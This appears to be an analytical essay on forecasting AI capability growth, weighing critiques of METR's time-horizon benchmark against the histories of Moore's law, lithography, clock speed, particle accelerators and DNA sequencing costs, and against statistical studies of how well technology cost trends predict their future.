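In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from company data that AI is far less capable at real work than benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He finds that benchmark extrapolations give horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

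The two sides of this comparison measure different things. The benchmark side is partly a forecast, because Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons at about five points per doubling. The highest 80% horizon he gives from METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That model is from early 2026, so the gap for the newest models may well be larger, but METR's chart alone doesn't establish a factor of 33.

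The human times also differ. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experts, a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, tuesdaybornwhale argues that people who know the project are the right comparison for predicting when AI will automate programming jobs. They are the right comparison for an employer deciding whom to hire, but measuring against experts instead of newcomers would change the slope only if the ratio between their times varied with task length.

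METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move AI time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time barely changed, so METR's data are a better guide to the rate of growth than to how long a task AI can do in an office.

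Naam's 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings. If that figure is correct and the gap stays constant, with both horizons doubling every 131 days, real work would trail the benchmark by about 22 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up even a large gap, so his case for much slower progress depends on the growth rates.

The evidence for this is thin. His claim about slower growth is based on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, and Google has published figures for only one period. The implied 50% horizon did not double even once in those four months. If it kept doubling every five months, the gap would widen by about a third each year against METR's trend since 2023, but would more than triple each year against the trend since 2024, which doubles every 89 days. So the gap may well be growing, but how fast depends mostly on which benchmark trend is right.

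OpenAI could settle much of this by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks, so that changes in what researchers delegate would not affect the results. It would also have to keep those tasks and close copies of them out of its training data.

### Marcus and the role of added tools

A critic could accept that performance is rising but doubt that the models themselves are improving much. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his May 2026 response to METR's result for Mythos Preview, Marcus says much of the recent advance probably came from added tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check results, and from harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). If so, the gains should be largest in programming and mathematics, where formal checking works best, and smaller elsewhere.

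That prediction fits METR's findings on judgment and the lack of any speed-up on WeirdML, where models have no outside tools. Marcus adds that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the broader Epoch index, which suggests some of its jump on METR's chart was specific to software. But he doesn't measure how much the tools contributed, and training on checkable tasks would produce the same pattern without new tools.

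Other results are hard to explain by tools alone. OpenAI's base models became much better at predicting unseen code in 2026, on a test that uses neither tools nor a harness. Ward and colleagues found that time horizons also grew when models had to answer directly, though about half as fast. When METR switched to other testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon grew by less than half a doubling. Both the old and new software were general-purpose, so a harness built for one kind of work might add more.

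A direct test would be to run a 2025 model in a 2026 harness and a 2026 model in a 2025 harness, on the same tasks. If most of the improvement came from the harness, Marcus would be right about its source, and future growth would depend on new tools or on models that use existing tools better. A tool that adds a fixed boost produces a one-time gain, but a code interpreter becomes more useful as models write better programs.

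Marcus also objects that 50% success is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. He acknowledges that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape at a much lower level, so on that chart the stricter standard shortens the horizon but doesn't show slower growth. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of how many online jobs AI can do, is closer to a test of whether gains carry over. Marcus expected Mythos Preview to score below 20% on it, and perhaps below 10%. A low score would confirm that software skill had not yet made AI a capable remote worker. To tell whether the gains were carrying over, we would have to compare growth in index scores over several generations of models with growth on METR's tasks.

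## How other technologies kept growing, and why some stopped

AI's growth has lasted about seven years, which is too short to show what happens to exponential growth as successive techniques reach their limits. Computer chips and particle accelerators have much longer records. In both fields, engineers replaced the main technique several times, and growth continued as long as new techniques kept arriving and someone could pay for them.

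### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most complex chips was doubling about every year. He extended the trend by a decade and predicted roughly 64,000 components per chip by 1975. The doubling time later settled at about two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, describes the number of transistors, the tiny switches that chips compute with, and does not directly describe speed.

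Computers had already gone through several kinds of switch. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) traces them from mechanical relays in the 1940s to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors by the 1960s and chips within another decade. Chip designers began with bipolar transistors, used denser NMOS ones for cheap computers by the late 1970s, and had mostly moved to CMOS by the mid-1980s.

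CMOS circuits switched more slowly than the ones they replaced, so a chart of switching speed would have shown a step backwards. But they drew power only while switching, about 1% of the time even in a busy machine, whereas the older circuits drew it all the time. This cut power use by a factor of more than 30, which allowed many more transistors on each chip.

The transistor kept changing after that. In 2007, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, Intel introduced new materials for the gate, the part that turns the current on and off. Moore called this the most significant change to the transistor since the 1960s. Flat transistors reached their limit around 2010, after five decades, and in 2011 Intel began producing FinFETs, in which the current runs through a thin upright fin. IEEE's *Moore's Law* explains that insulating layers had become only a few atoms thick, so current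 leaked through them, and the new shape gave better control over the current. The next design, the nanosheet, surrounds the current with the gate on all sides.

Further changes are planned, but the steps are getting smaller. The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports the plans of imec, a Belgian chip research centre. Imec expects the 2028 generation to have gates 45 nanometres apart and standard cells 115 nanometres high, and the next, in 2030 or 2031, to reduce these to 42 and 98 nanometres. Multiplying the two dimensions for each generation shows that about 26% more cells would fit in the same area after two to three years. At that rate, density would double every six to nine years, though designs that stack transistors could bring a larger gain later.

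*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) similarly reports that improvements in density, power and cost have now become very slow, and that very large research efforts yield small gains. Chipmakers can't build capacity fast enough for their customers, so weak demand can't explain the slowdown.

Planning also helped keep the trend regular. Making smaller transistors requires new printing machines, chemicals and design software, which come from different companies and have to be ready at the same time. A shared target date lets each supplier plan for the same generation. IEEE describes Moore's law as an industry target as much as a physical regularity, and according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the industry began using it to drive a common roadmap in 1998. For the final edition of that roadmap, the industry planned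 around the needs of applications instead. So Moore's law was smooth partly because companies scheduled their work to match it, and new techniques arrived more regularly than independent discoveries would have.

### The limit that kept moving

Smaller transistors also need finer printing. In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon (the resist). In the late 1960s, such machines cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). By 1994, they cost two to three million dollars and printed features well under one micron wide.

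Experts had been predicting the end of the method since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, investigated why they were wrong, using cost and sales data on every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviews with more than a hundred people. The predictions started from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k₁ · λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens), and k₁ is a constant that depends on the optics and the resist. Experts in the late 1970s took k₁ to be 1 and NA to be at most 0.167, and they did not expect to use wavelengths below about 240 nanometres. These values give a limit of 1.44 microns.

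They ruled out larger lenses because the depth over which the image stays sharp, 0.5 · λ / NA², shrinks faster than the features do as NA increases. Chipmakers wanted that depth to be three times the smallest feature. Setting 0.5 · λ / NA² equal to 3 · λ / NA gives NA = 1/6, almost exactly the supposed maximum. The 3 was only what factories needed at the time, so the limit did not follow from physics alone, though it seemed to.

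| | Assumed in the late 1970s | Possible by 1994 | Effect on the smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (λ) | 240 nanometres | 240 nanometres | None |
| Numerical aperture (NA) | 0.167 | 0.50 | 3 times smaller |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 (0.8 in production) | 2 times smaller |
| Smallest feature | 1.44 microns | 0.24 microns | 6 times smaller |

The last row follows from the formula. The whole sixfold gain came from the aperture and k₁, which experts had treated as fixed. The machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which are hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with lenses appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then made lenses much larger than anyone had expected. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the feature size. Better resists and tighter control of production lowered k₁.

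By 1994 experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a successor within three or four years, but that forecast failed too. Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* reports that an expert warned in early 2002 that the 45-nanometre generation would need a different technology, unless some invention significantly changed optical lithography. The industry then passed 45 nanometres "without fanfare". The expert had allowed for that outcome, so the warning was a version of the renewal claim rather than the exhaustion claim.

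The repeated false alarms were expensive. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which seemed the natural successor because of its much shorter wavelength. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns. By the time of Henderson's study, they had to reach 0.1 microns to be worth buying, because optical lithography had improved so much. Electron beams, the other favoured successor, helped to extend optical lithography. Mask makers adopted them to produce the finer masks that optical machines needed, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*.

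Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, as Henderson summarises it, found that engineers misjudged limits in much the same way. Individual components often improved dramatically when people expected little further improvement. Christensen considered the technology too complex to forecast accurately. He also found that a company's prediction could be self-fulfilling, because managers who expected a component to reach its limit moved money to a competing technology.

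That makes a flattening curve harder to interpret. Progress may have slowed because engineers reached a limit, or because they expected to reach one and stopped trying. Comparing companies can help distinguish these explanations, because a physical limit should stop all of them at about the same level. Competition can also speed up progress. Henderson cites research by Utterback and Kim which found that home iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting all improved markedly once a newer rival threatened them.

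### Why clock speed stopped rising

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, also grew exponentially until about 2004. This growth depended on a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ (typically 1.4 per generation) and lower the voltage by the same factor, its capacitance also falls by κ. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by κ · κ² = κ³. The same area holds κ² times as many transistors, each switching κ times as often, so the heat per unit of area doesn't change.

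| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× |
| Heat per unit of area | 1× | 2× |

The second column shows Dennard scaling, which gave chip designers twice as many transistors each generation, running 40% faster, with no extra heat. The third column shows the calculated effect when the voltage can't fall any further. Heat then doubles every generation, and would still rise by 40% if the clock speed were frozen. Lowering the voltage became difficult in the early 2000s, partly because transistors leak more current when they switch at very low voltages. *Computing beyond Moore Law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004.

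Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's relationship allowed. They did this with deeper pipelining, which divides the handling of each instruction into more stages, like an assembly line. Each stage then has less to do, so the clock can tick faster. In slides from 2005, the computer architect Doug Burger attributed growth of about 17% a year to faster transistors and about 18% a year from 1990 to 2004 to deeper pipelining. Together these compounded to nearly 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

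Pipelining made clocks about ten times faster over those 14 years, then stopped producing gains because of its power consumption and diminishing returns. It was a one-time gain, though it took 14 years to arrive in full. During that time, no one could have told from the clock-speed curve alone that half the growth came from a technique that would run out.

Part of the growth also came from letting processors produce more heat. The National Research Council gives the example of a Hewlett-Packard processor from the early 1980s that produced 7 watts, a remarkable amount at the time. As fans and heat sinks improved, later processors approached 130 watts, which is as much as air cooling can remove, so designers couldn't repeat that nearly twentyfold increase.

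Growth in clock speeds stopped abruptly. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a top Intel processor from 2014, which ran at 4.0 gigahertz, with one from 2004 that was only marginally slower. Ten more years of 40% annual growth would have brought clock speeds above 100 gigahertz. Improvements in transistor speed alone, which Burger expected to continue for some time, would have raised them to about 18 gigahertz. Chipmakers could still build faster transistors, but they couldn't cool a chip that ran them all at full speed.

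Growth in single-processor performance also slowed, though less abruptly. A chart by David Patterson in Burger's slides shows performance growing by 25% a year at first, then 52%, then 20%. The doubling time fell from about three years to 20 months, then rose to nearly four years. Somebody who saw only the first two periods would have correctly concluded that progress was accelerating.

Transistor counts kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. This helps only programs that can divide their work among processors, and the National Research Council warned that such chips would soon reach power limits too. How long exponential growth lasted therefore depends on the measure. Clock speed stopped growing exponentially in about 2004, while transistor counts kept growing at the same pace for at least another decade.

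### What each doubling cost

Keeping that pace took far more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Transistor counts grew at a stable rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, fell by the same factor. That rise works out to about 7% a year, which means research effort doubled every decade. The transistor count doubled roughly 20 times, and each doubling took on average about 15% more effort than the one before.

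Bloom et al.'s definition of an idea has drawn most of the criticism. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that it assumes each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the related objection that a chip is more than 30 million times as dense after 25 doublings, so it's unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first.

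Both objections are fair if the question is whether researchers are running out of ideas. They matter much less for whether exponential growth can last, because that depends on percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues accept this, writing that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Guzey and colleagues also dispute how robust the 18-fold figure is, but constant effort could explain the trend only if that figure were wrong by a very large factor.

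A deeper objection is that the rising research effort needed to improve one technology doesn't tell us how much effort its replacement will need. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist working a century or two earlier would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, with no way of knowing that transistors would make them obsolete. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues also look at the whole economy, and find that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Guzey and colleagues reject their measure of economy-wide innovation, so this finding is less settled than the one about chips.

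The rising effort put into improving chips fits the search models described earlier. The industry could afford that effort for four decades because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for work on the next.

### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators improved exponentially before computer chips did. They use electric fields to push particles such as protons to high speeds, so that their collisions reveal smaller structures. Stanley Livingston, who helped build the first cyclotron, plotted each new machine's energy against the year it started operating. The record energies rose along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, though each type of machine leveled off. Sessler (1988), in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques*, stressed that only the envelope, the line through the best machines of each period, was exponential, and concluded that staying near it would take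 new techniques.

Ernest Lawrence and Stanley Livingston ran the first cyclotron at Berkeley in 1931, and it was about four inches across, according to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*. A magnet bent the particles into a spiral, and an electric field accelerated them on every turn. This works only while the particles stay synchronized with the field. They lose synchronization as they approach the speed of light, which limits the useful energy of a simple cyclotron.

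Rossi (2019), in *Particle accelerators*, lists the breakthroughs that raised particle energies further. Designers first learned to adjust the electric and magnetic fields together as the particles gained energy. This worked because of phase stability, which pulls early and late particles back towards the middle of the group. Strong focusing then squeezed the beam into a narrower pipe, which allowed smaller magnets. Colliding two beams head-on wasted less energy than firing one at a fixed target. Finally, superconducting magnets produced stronger fields than ordinary ones could sustain.

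Proton energies in particle accelerators rose from a few million electronvolts to 7 trillion, the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. That is about 20 doublings in some 80 years, or one every four years.

Livingston charts usually show even faster growth because of the unit they use. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* explains that the standard measure is the energy a particle would need to produce the same collision with a stationary proton. For two colliding proton beams of energy E, that equivalent energy is approximately

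E_eq = 2E² / mc²,

where mc², the energy contained in a proton's mass, is 0.94 billion electronvolts. As beamjockey (2009), in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, reports, the previous record beam energy was 0.98 TeV, at the Tevatron near Chicago. Going from 0.98 to 7 TeV is a sevenfold increase in beam energy and a 51-fold increase in equivalent energy. The measure isn't wrong, since physicists do care about the energy of the collision. But colliding beams brought a large jump on this scale and then doubled the slope of the line, even if beam energy kept growing at the same rate as before.

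Machines that collide electrons with positrons are an exception to the usual pattern of new technologies replacing old ones. *What can we expect from future accelerators*, a talk from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, charted them separately and showed that their energies had also grown exponentially, but with a single technology, the storage ring. So exponential growth can last for a while on one technique if builders keep making it larger. The talk also raised the question of whether this trend, or the one that relied on successive technologies, could continue.

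Size was the difficulty for rings of both kinds. The energy of a fast proton in a ring is roughly

E ≈ 0.3 · B · R,

with E in billions of electronvolts, the magnetic field B in tesla and the bending radius R in metres. With the same magnets, twice the energy needs a ring twice as large. From Lawrence's first cyclotron to the LHC, whose ring is 27 kilometres around, the diameter grew about 85,000-fold. Much of the exponential came from building bigger machines, and superconducting magnets reduced the necessary size without removing the problem.

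The trend has since slowed sharply. The LHC began collecting data at 3.5 TeV per beam in 2010 and has roughly doubled that since. At the historical rate of four doublings in 16 years, beams would have reached about 56 TeV by now. Such a machine is physically possible. In 1993, the US Congress cancelled a partly built collider designed for 20 TeV per beam because its expected cost kept rising. Research accelerators have no customers whose purchases could pay for larger ones, so each increase in energy depends on governments agreeing to spend more than last time.

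### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading DNA fell over two decades, and the decline included a sudden acceleration. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which restates official US figures, puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. On average, the cost halved every 14 months. If it had halved every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, a genome would still have cost about $73,000 in 2022.

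Costs rarely fell at that average rate. Until the end of 2007 they fell steadily while laboratories used the Sanger method, which reads DNA by making copies that stop at known letters. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) dates the sudden break from Moore's law to January 2008, when its sequencing centres switched to second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of fragments at once. DataHub describes the change as a decade of cost reduction in a single year. From about 2012 costs fell much more slowly, until another generation of machines brought the cost close to $1,000.

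In 2010 a forecaster could reasonably have taken this for a trend break. Later data make it look more like a very large one-time gain spread over about four years. The cost stayed far below the old trend but didn't keep falling at the pace of 2008. The date of the break reflects when large centres adopted the machines rather than when somebody invented them.

The figures from before and after the switch to second-generation machines aren't fully comparable. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the newer machines read shorter stretches of DNA, which are harder to assemble into a genome. The institute accounts for this in its cost per genome but not in its cost per million letters. It also had no single accepted measure of accuracy for the new machines and relied on the manufacturers' quality scores. These problems couldn't explain a drop of that size, but they make its exact steepness uncertain.

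### Why some trends outlasted others

Physical limits mattered in all these cases, but they were seldom the limits people were watching. Lithographers worried about the wavelength of light while lenses and resists gave them a further sixfold improvement. Heat limited clock speed, but charts of clock speed didn't show heat. The Livingston chart likewise leaves out the price of the machines. To estimate how long a trend can last, a forecaster should ask which other quantities have to grow with it and how much further each can grow.

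Whether a technology keeps growing probably depends more on how fast the cost rises with each step than on how far the technology is from any ultimate limit. For chips, each doubling took about 15% more research effort than the last, so ten doublings raised the effort about fourfold. For an accelerator with unchanged magnets, each doubling of energy needs a ring twice as large, so ten doublings need one about a thousand times as large. An industry with growing sales can pay for four times as much research, but nobody can pay for a ring a thousand times as large. This comparison uses research effort for chips and ring size for accelerators, and it leaves out the rising price of chip factories, but the difference is too large for those details to reverse it.

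Some trends lasted longer because engineers had several ways to continue them. To fit more transistors on a chip, they could change the light, the lens, the resist, the gate material or the shape of the transistor, and a delay in one didn't block the others. Clock speed grew mainly through faster transistors and deeper pipelines. One of these sources was finished by 2004, and heat prevented designers from using the other. Having several routes doesn't help if they all depend on the same scarce resource, and both of these depended on power.

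Whether growth continues also depends on how broadly we describe the technology. Growth in a broad measure such as computing performance can continue after any one technique stops improving, while growth in a narrow measure such as clock speed ends with the technique it describes. Vacuum tubes stopped improving, for example, but computing kept growing because transistors replaced them. The National Research Council cites Ray Kurzweil's estimate that computer performance grew exponentially throughout the 20th century and even accelerated. It accepts the growth but calls the exact numbers debatable.

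### The trends that nobody remembers

The trends in Moore's law and the Livingston chart are famous because they lasted, so these histories are a poor guide to how long exponential growth typically lasts. Suppose that 100 technologies start out growing exponentially and each has an even chance of stopping in any decade. After 40 years, about six will still be growing, and those are the ones people will write about. Their long records would make them look durable, but each would still have only an even chance of growing through the next decade.

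Kurzweil's century-long curve involves another kind of selection. Its early points are relays and vacuum tubes because those turned out to be the ancestors of modern computers. Guzey and colleagues know of no evidence that the number of gears, relays or vacuum tubes in machines ever grew exponentially.

Exponential growth was not the rule even among technologies that economists chose to study. Guzey and colleagues point out that the crop yields in Bloom's data rose linearly despite decades of research. US life expectancy did not grow exponentially either. It rose by 0.38 years per year from 1900 to 1949 and by only 0.18 from 1950 to 2010.

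Chart-makers add to the effect by presenting new trends in the style of famous ones. The historian Joseph November notes that NHGRI's chart of genome costs uses a logarithmic scale, as many charts of Moore's law do. The comparison makes the speed of the change easy to see, but it also encourages readers to expect the trend to last as long as Moore's law, even though genome costs had followed a quite different path.

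## How well technology trends have predicted their own future

Famous trends are a biased sample, so several research groups have collected cost records for dozens of technologies, including many ordinary products such as beer, polystyrene and titanium dioxide. They test forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means extrapolating from only the data up to some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened next. This gives a base rate for how far ahead a forecaster can trust a trend, whatever produced it.

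### Two laws that are hard to tell apart

Most of these tests compare two rules. The first extends Moore's law from transistors to any technology and assumes that cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = B · e^(−mt).

The second, Wright's law, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It assumes that cost falls as a power of x, the total number of units ever produced:

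cost = B · x^(−w).

If the exponent w in Wright's law is 0.38, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. Progress would stop under Wright's law if production stopped, but it would continue under Moore's law, where it depends only on time.

In 1979 Sahal pointed out why past data seldom show which law holds. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = A · e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting that into Moore's law gives

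cost ∝ x^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated m, g and w separately for 51 technologies and found that Sahal's identity held well for most of them. Four examples from their data follow, with m and g as logarithmic rates, so that 0.121 means a fall of about 11% a year.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year (m) | Growth in cumulative production per year (g) | m/g | Measured w |
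|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer (Japan) | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is worst for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. For most products, cumulative production follows a smooth exponential even when yearly output fluctuates, because each year's output adds only a little to the existing total.

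Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially, as solar power production must before long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with a plausible slowdown in deployment, predicts $12 to $15.

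AI has the same problem, with training compute in place of production. Compute and METR's time horizon have both grown roughly exponentially, so the horizon could depend on compute, as in a Wright-type rule, or simply on time, as in a Moore-type rule. If compute growth slows from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, the Wright-type rule predicts that the horizon's long-run doubling time will lengthen from 196 days to about 246, while the Moore-type rule predicts no change. Neither rule can be used to test whether growth needs new techniques.

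### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected every record they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which gave them 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other fields. They compared six forecasting rules, including Moore's law, Wright's law and a rule based on yearly output alone.

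Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, though the gap grew slightly at longer range. Based on the fitted error curve, the typical error was about 10% one year ahead, 50% ten years ahead and a factor of three twenty years ahead. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. The costs of beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

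One of the six rules, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The single sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data also matched past data well but forecast poorly.

### Why a one-time gain lasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how wide a forecast's error bars should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

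y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n(t) with standard deviation K. Adding up the years gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t).

The sum includes every past shock. The usual straight-line fit to a logarithmic chart instead assumes that y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t), where only the current year's shock affects y(t) and the series is expected to return to its line the next year.

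The two assumptions lead to different forecasts after a one-time gain. In the earlier example, a capability doubled every six months until a discovery tripled it overnight. If the capability must return to its old trend line, growth should pause until the line catches up. If it follows a random walk, the gain is permanent, and the capability is expected to keep doubling every six months from its new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

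A one-time gain can still make a forecaster overestimate the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ as the average yearly change over the last m years, which depends only on the first and last values in that window. With a five-year window, the tripling adds 0.32 doublings a year to the estimate, and the doubling time seems to fall from 6 months to 5.2. With a 16-year window, it seems to fall only to 5.7. The gain looks like a small trend break until the discovery drops out of the window and the error disappears.

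### How the error band widens

The forecast error has two parts. Over τ years, the future shocks add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and this mistake repeats every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Together,

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first part dominates at short range, where the error grows with the square root of time. Once τ exceeds m, the second part dominates and the error grows in proportion to time.

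For solar panels in 2013, Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. One year ahead, the expected squared error is 0.0225 × (1 + 1/33) = 0.023, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. A range of two standard deviations either way therefore runs from the forecast divided by 1.36 to the forecast multiplied by 1.36. Five years ahead, the expected squared error is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/33) = 0.13, the standard deviation is 0.36 and the factor is 2.05. The table below continues the calculation.

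| Years ahead | Expected cost (2013 = 100) | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67 to 123 | 67 to 123 |
| 5 | 61 | 30 to 125 | 24 to 156 |
| 10 | 37 | 12 to 109 | 9 to 158 |
| 20 | 14 | 2 to 74 | 1 to 136 |

The last column accounts for the tendency of good years to follow good years. In Farmer and Lafond's extended model, a shock has a second effect the following year, 0.63 times as large as the first, and none after that. A shock can therefore look like a faster trend for two years without changing the long-run slope. Part of the correlation between years may come from using yearly averages of cost.

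The exact cost is harder to predict further ahead, but the direction is easier to predict. With correlated shocks, the chance that panels cost more than in 2013 is 26% after one year, 14% after five, and about 5% by 2030.

Panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and the ten-year forecast from that price had a median of 30 cents for 2023, with a range from 7 cents to $1.29. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a 2023 cost of 26 cents in 2020 dollars, which would be less in 2013 dollars. The median was quite accurate, but the actual price was unlikely to fall outside such a wide range.

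### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

One successful forecast proves little, so Farmer and Lafond tested their method on past data for 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as their formula predicts when it assumes correlated shocks. Assuming independent shocks gave predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at the longest range progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

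Farmer and Lafond also tried longer windows of past changes, and forecasts kept improving up to 16 years, the longest window in their main comparison. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Some technologies in the sample had clear trend breaks, but these were too small or too rare to spoil the method overall.

The test probably makes trends look somewhat more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, US corn and nuclear power. They used the full record to choose, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They could therefore have dropped a technology whose costs fell for a decade and then rose again.

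### Later tests

When Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws again on 51 of these technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they used actual future production in its forecasts, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They warn that their records come from published experience curves, so technologies that never followed such a curve are probably missing.

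In a simpler test, described in the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the counts from those years fell within the predicted range.

Energy costs were harder to forecast. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Model-based extrapolation was more accurate than expert judgment, but both underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes across the energy sector probably caused this. If so, the errors were related, and pooling more energy technologies would not have averaged them out. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also narrower than the models'.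 They may be too narrow, because past expert forecasts have often been seriously overconfident, as Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

The slope of a trend sometimes changes. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of the cost of reaching orbit, finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law almost perfectly. But its test for trend breaks suggests that costs have fallen more per doubling of cumulative payload since 2010 than before.

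Wind power shows how a trend can slow even when the trends in its components continue unchanged. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of a wind farm into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, both parts of the cost have fallen by about 12% a year, and they forecast no such floor. Extrapolating the total cost of wind power would miss the slowdown, just as a chart of overall AI capability could hide one ability that isn't improving.

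### How often trends jump

The cost records contain few sudden leaps, so the research group AI Impacts searched for them in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. Another 53 brought smaller jumps or came in trends too irregular for the group to be sure.

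Nearly a third of the trends had at least one large jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. But AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested they contained a jump, and it offered a bounty for suggestions. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with large jumps as an upper limit at best. AI Impacts says it did not try to estimate how often jumps occur in arbitrary trends.

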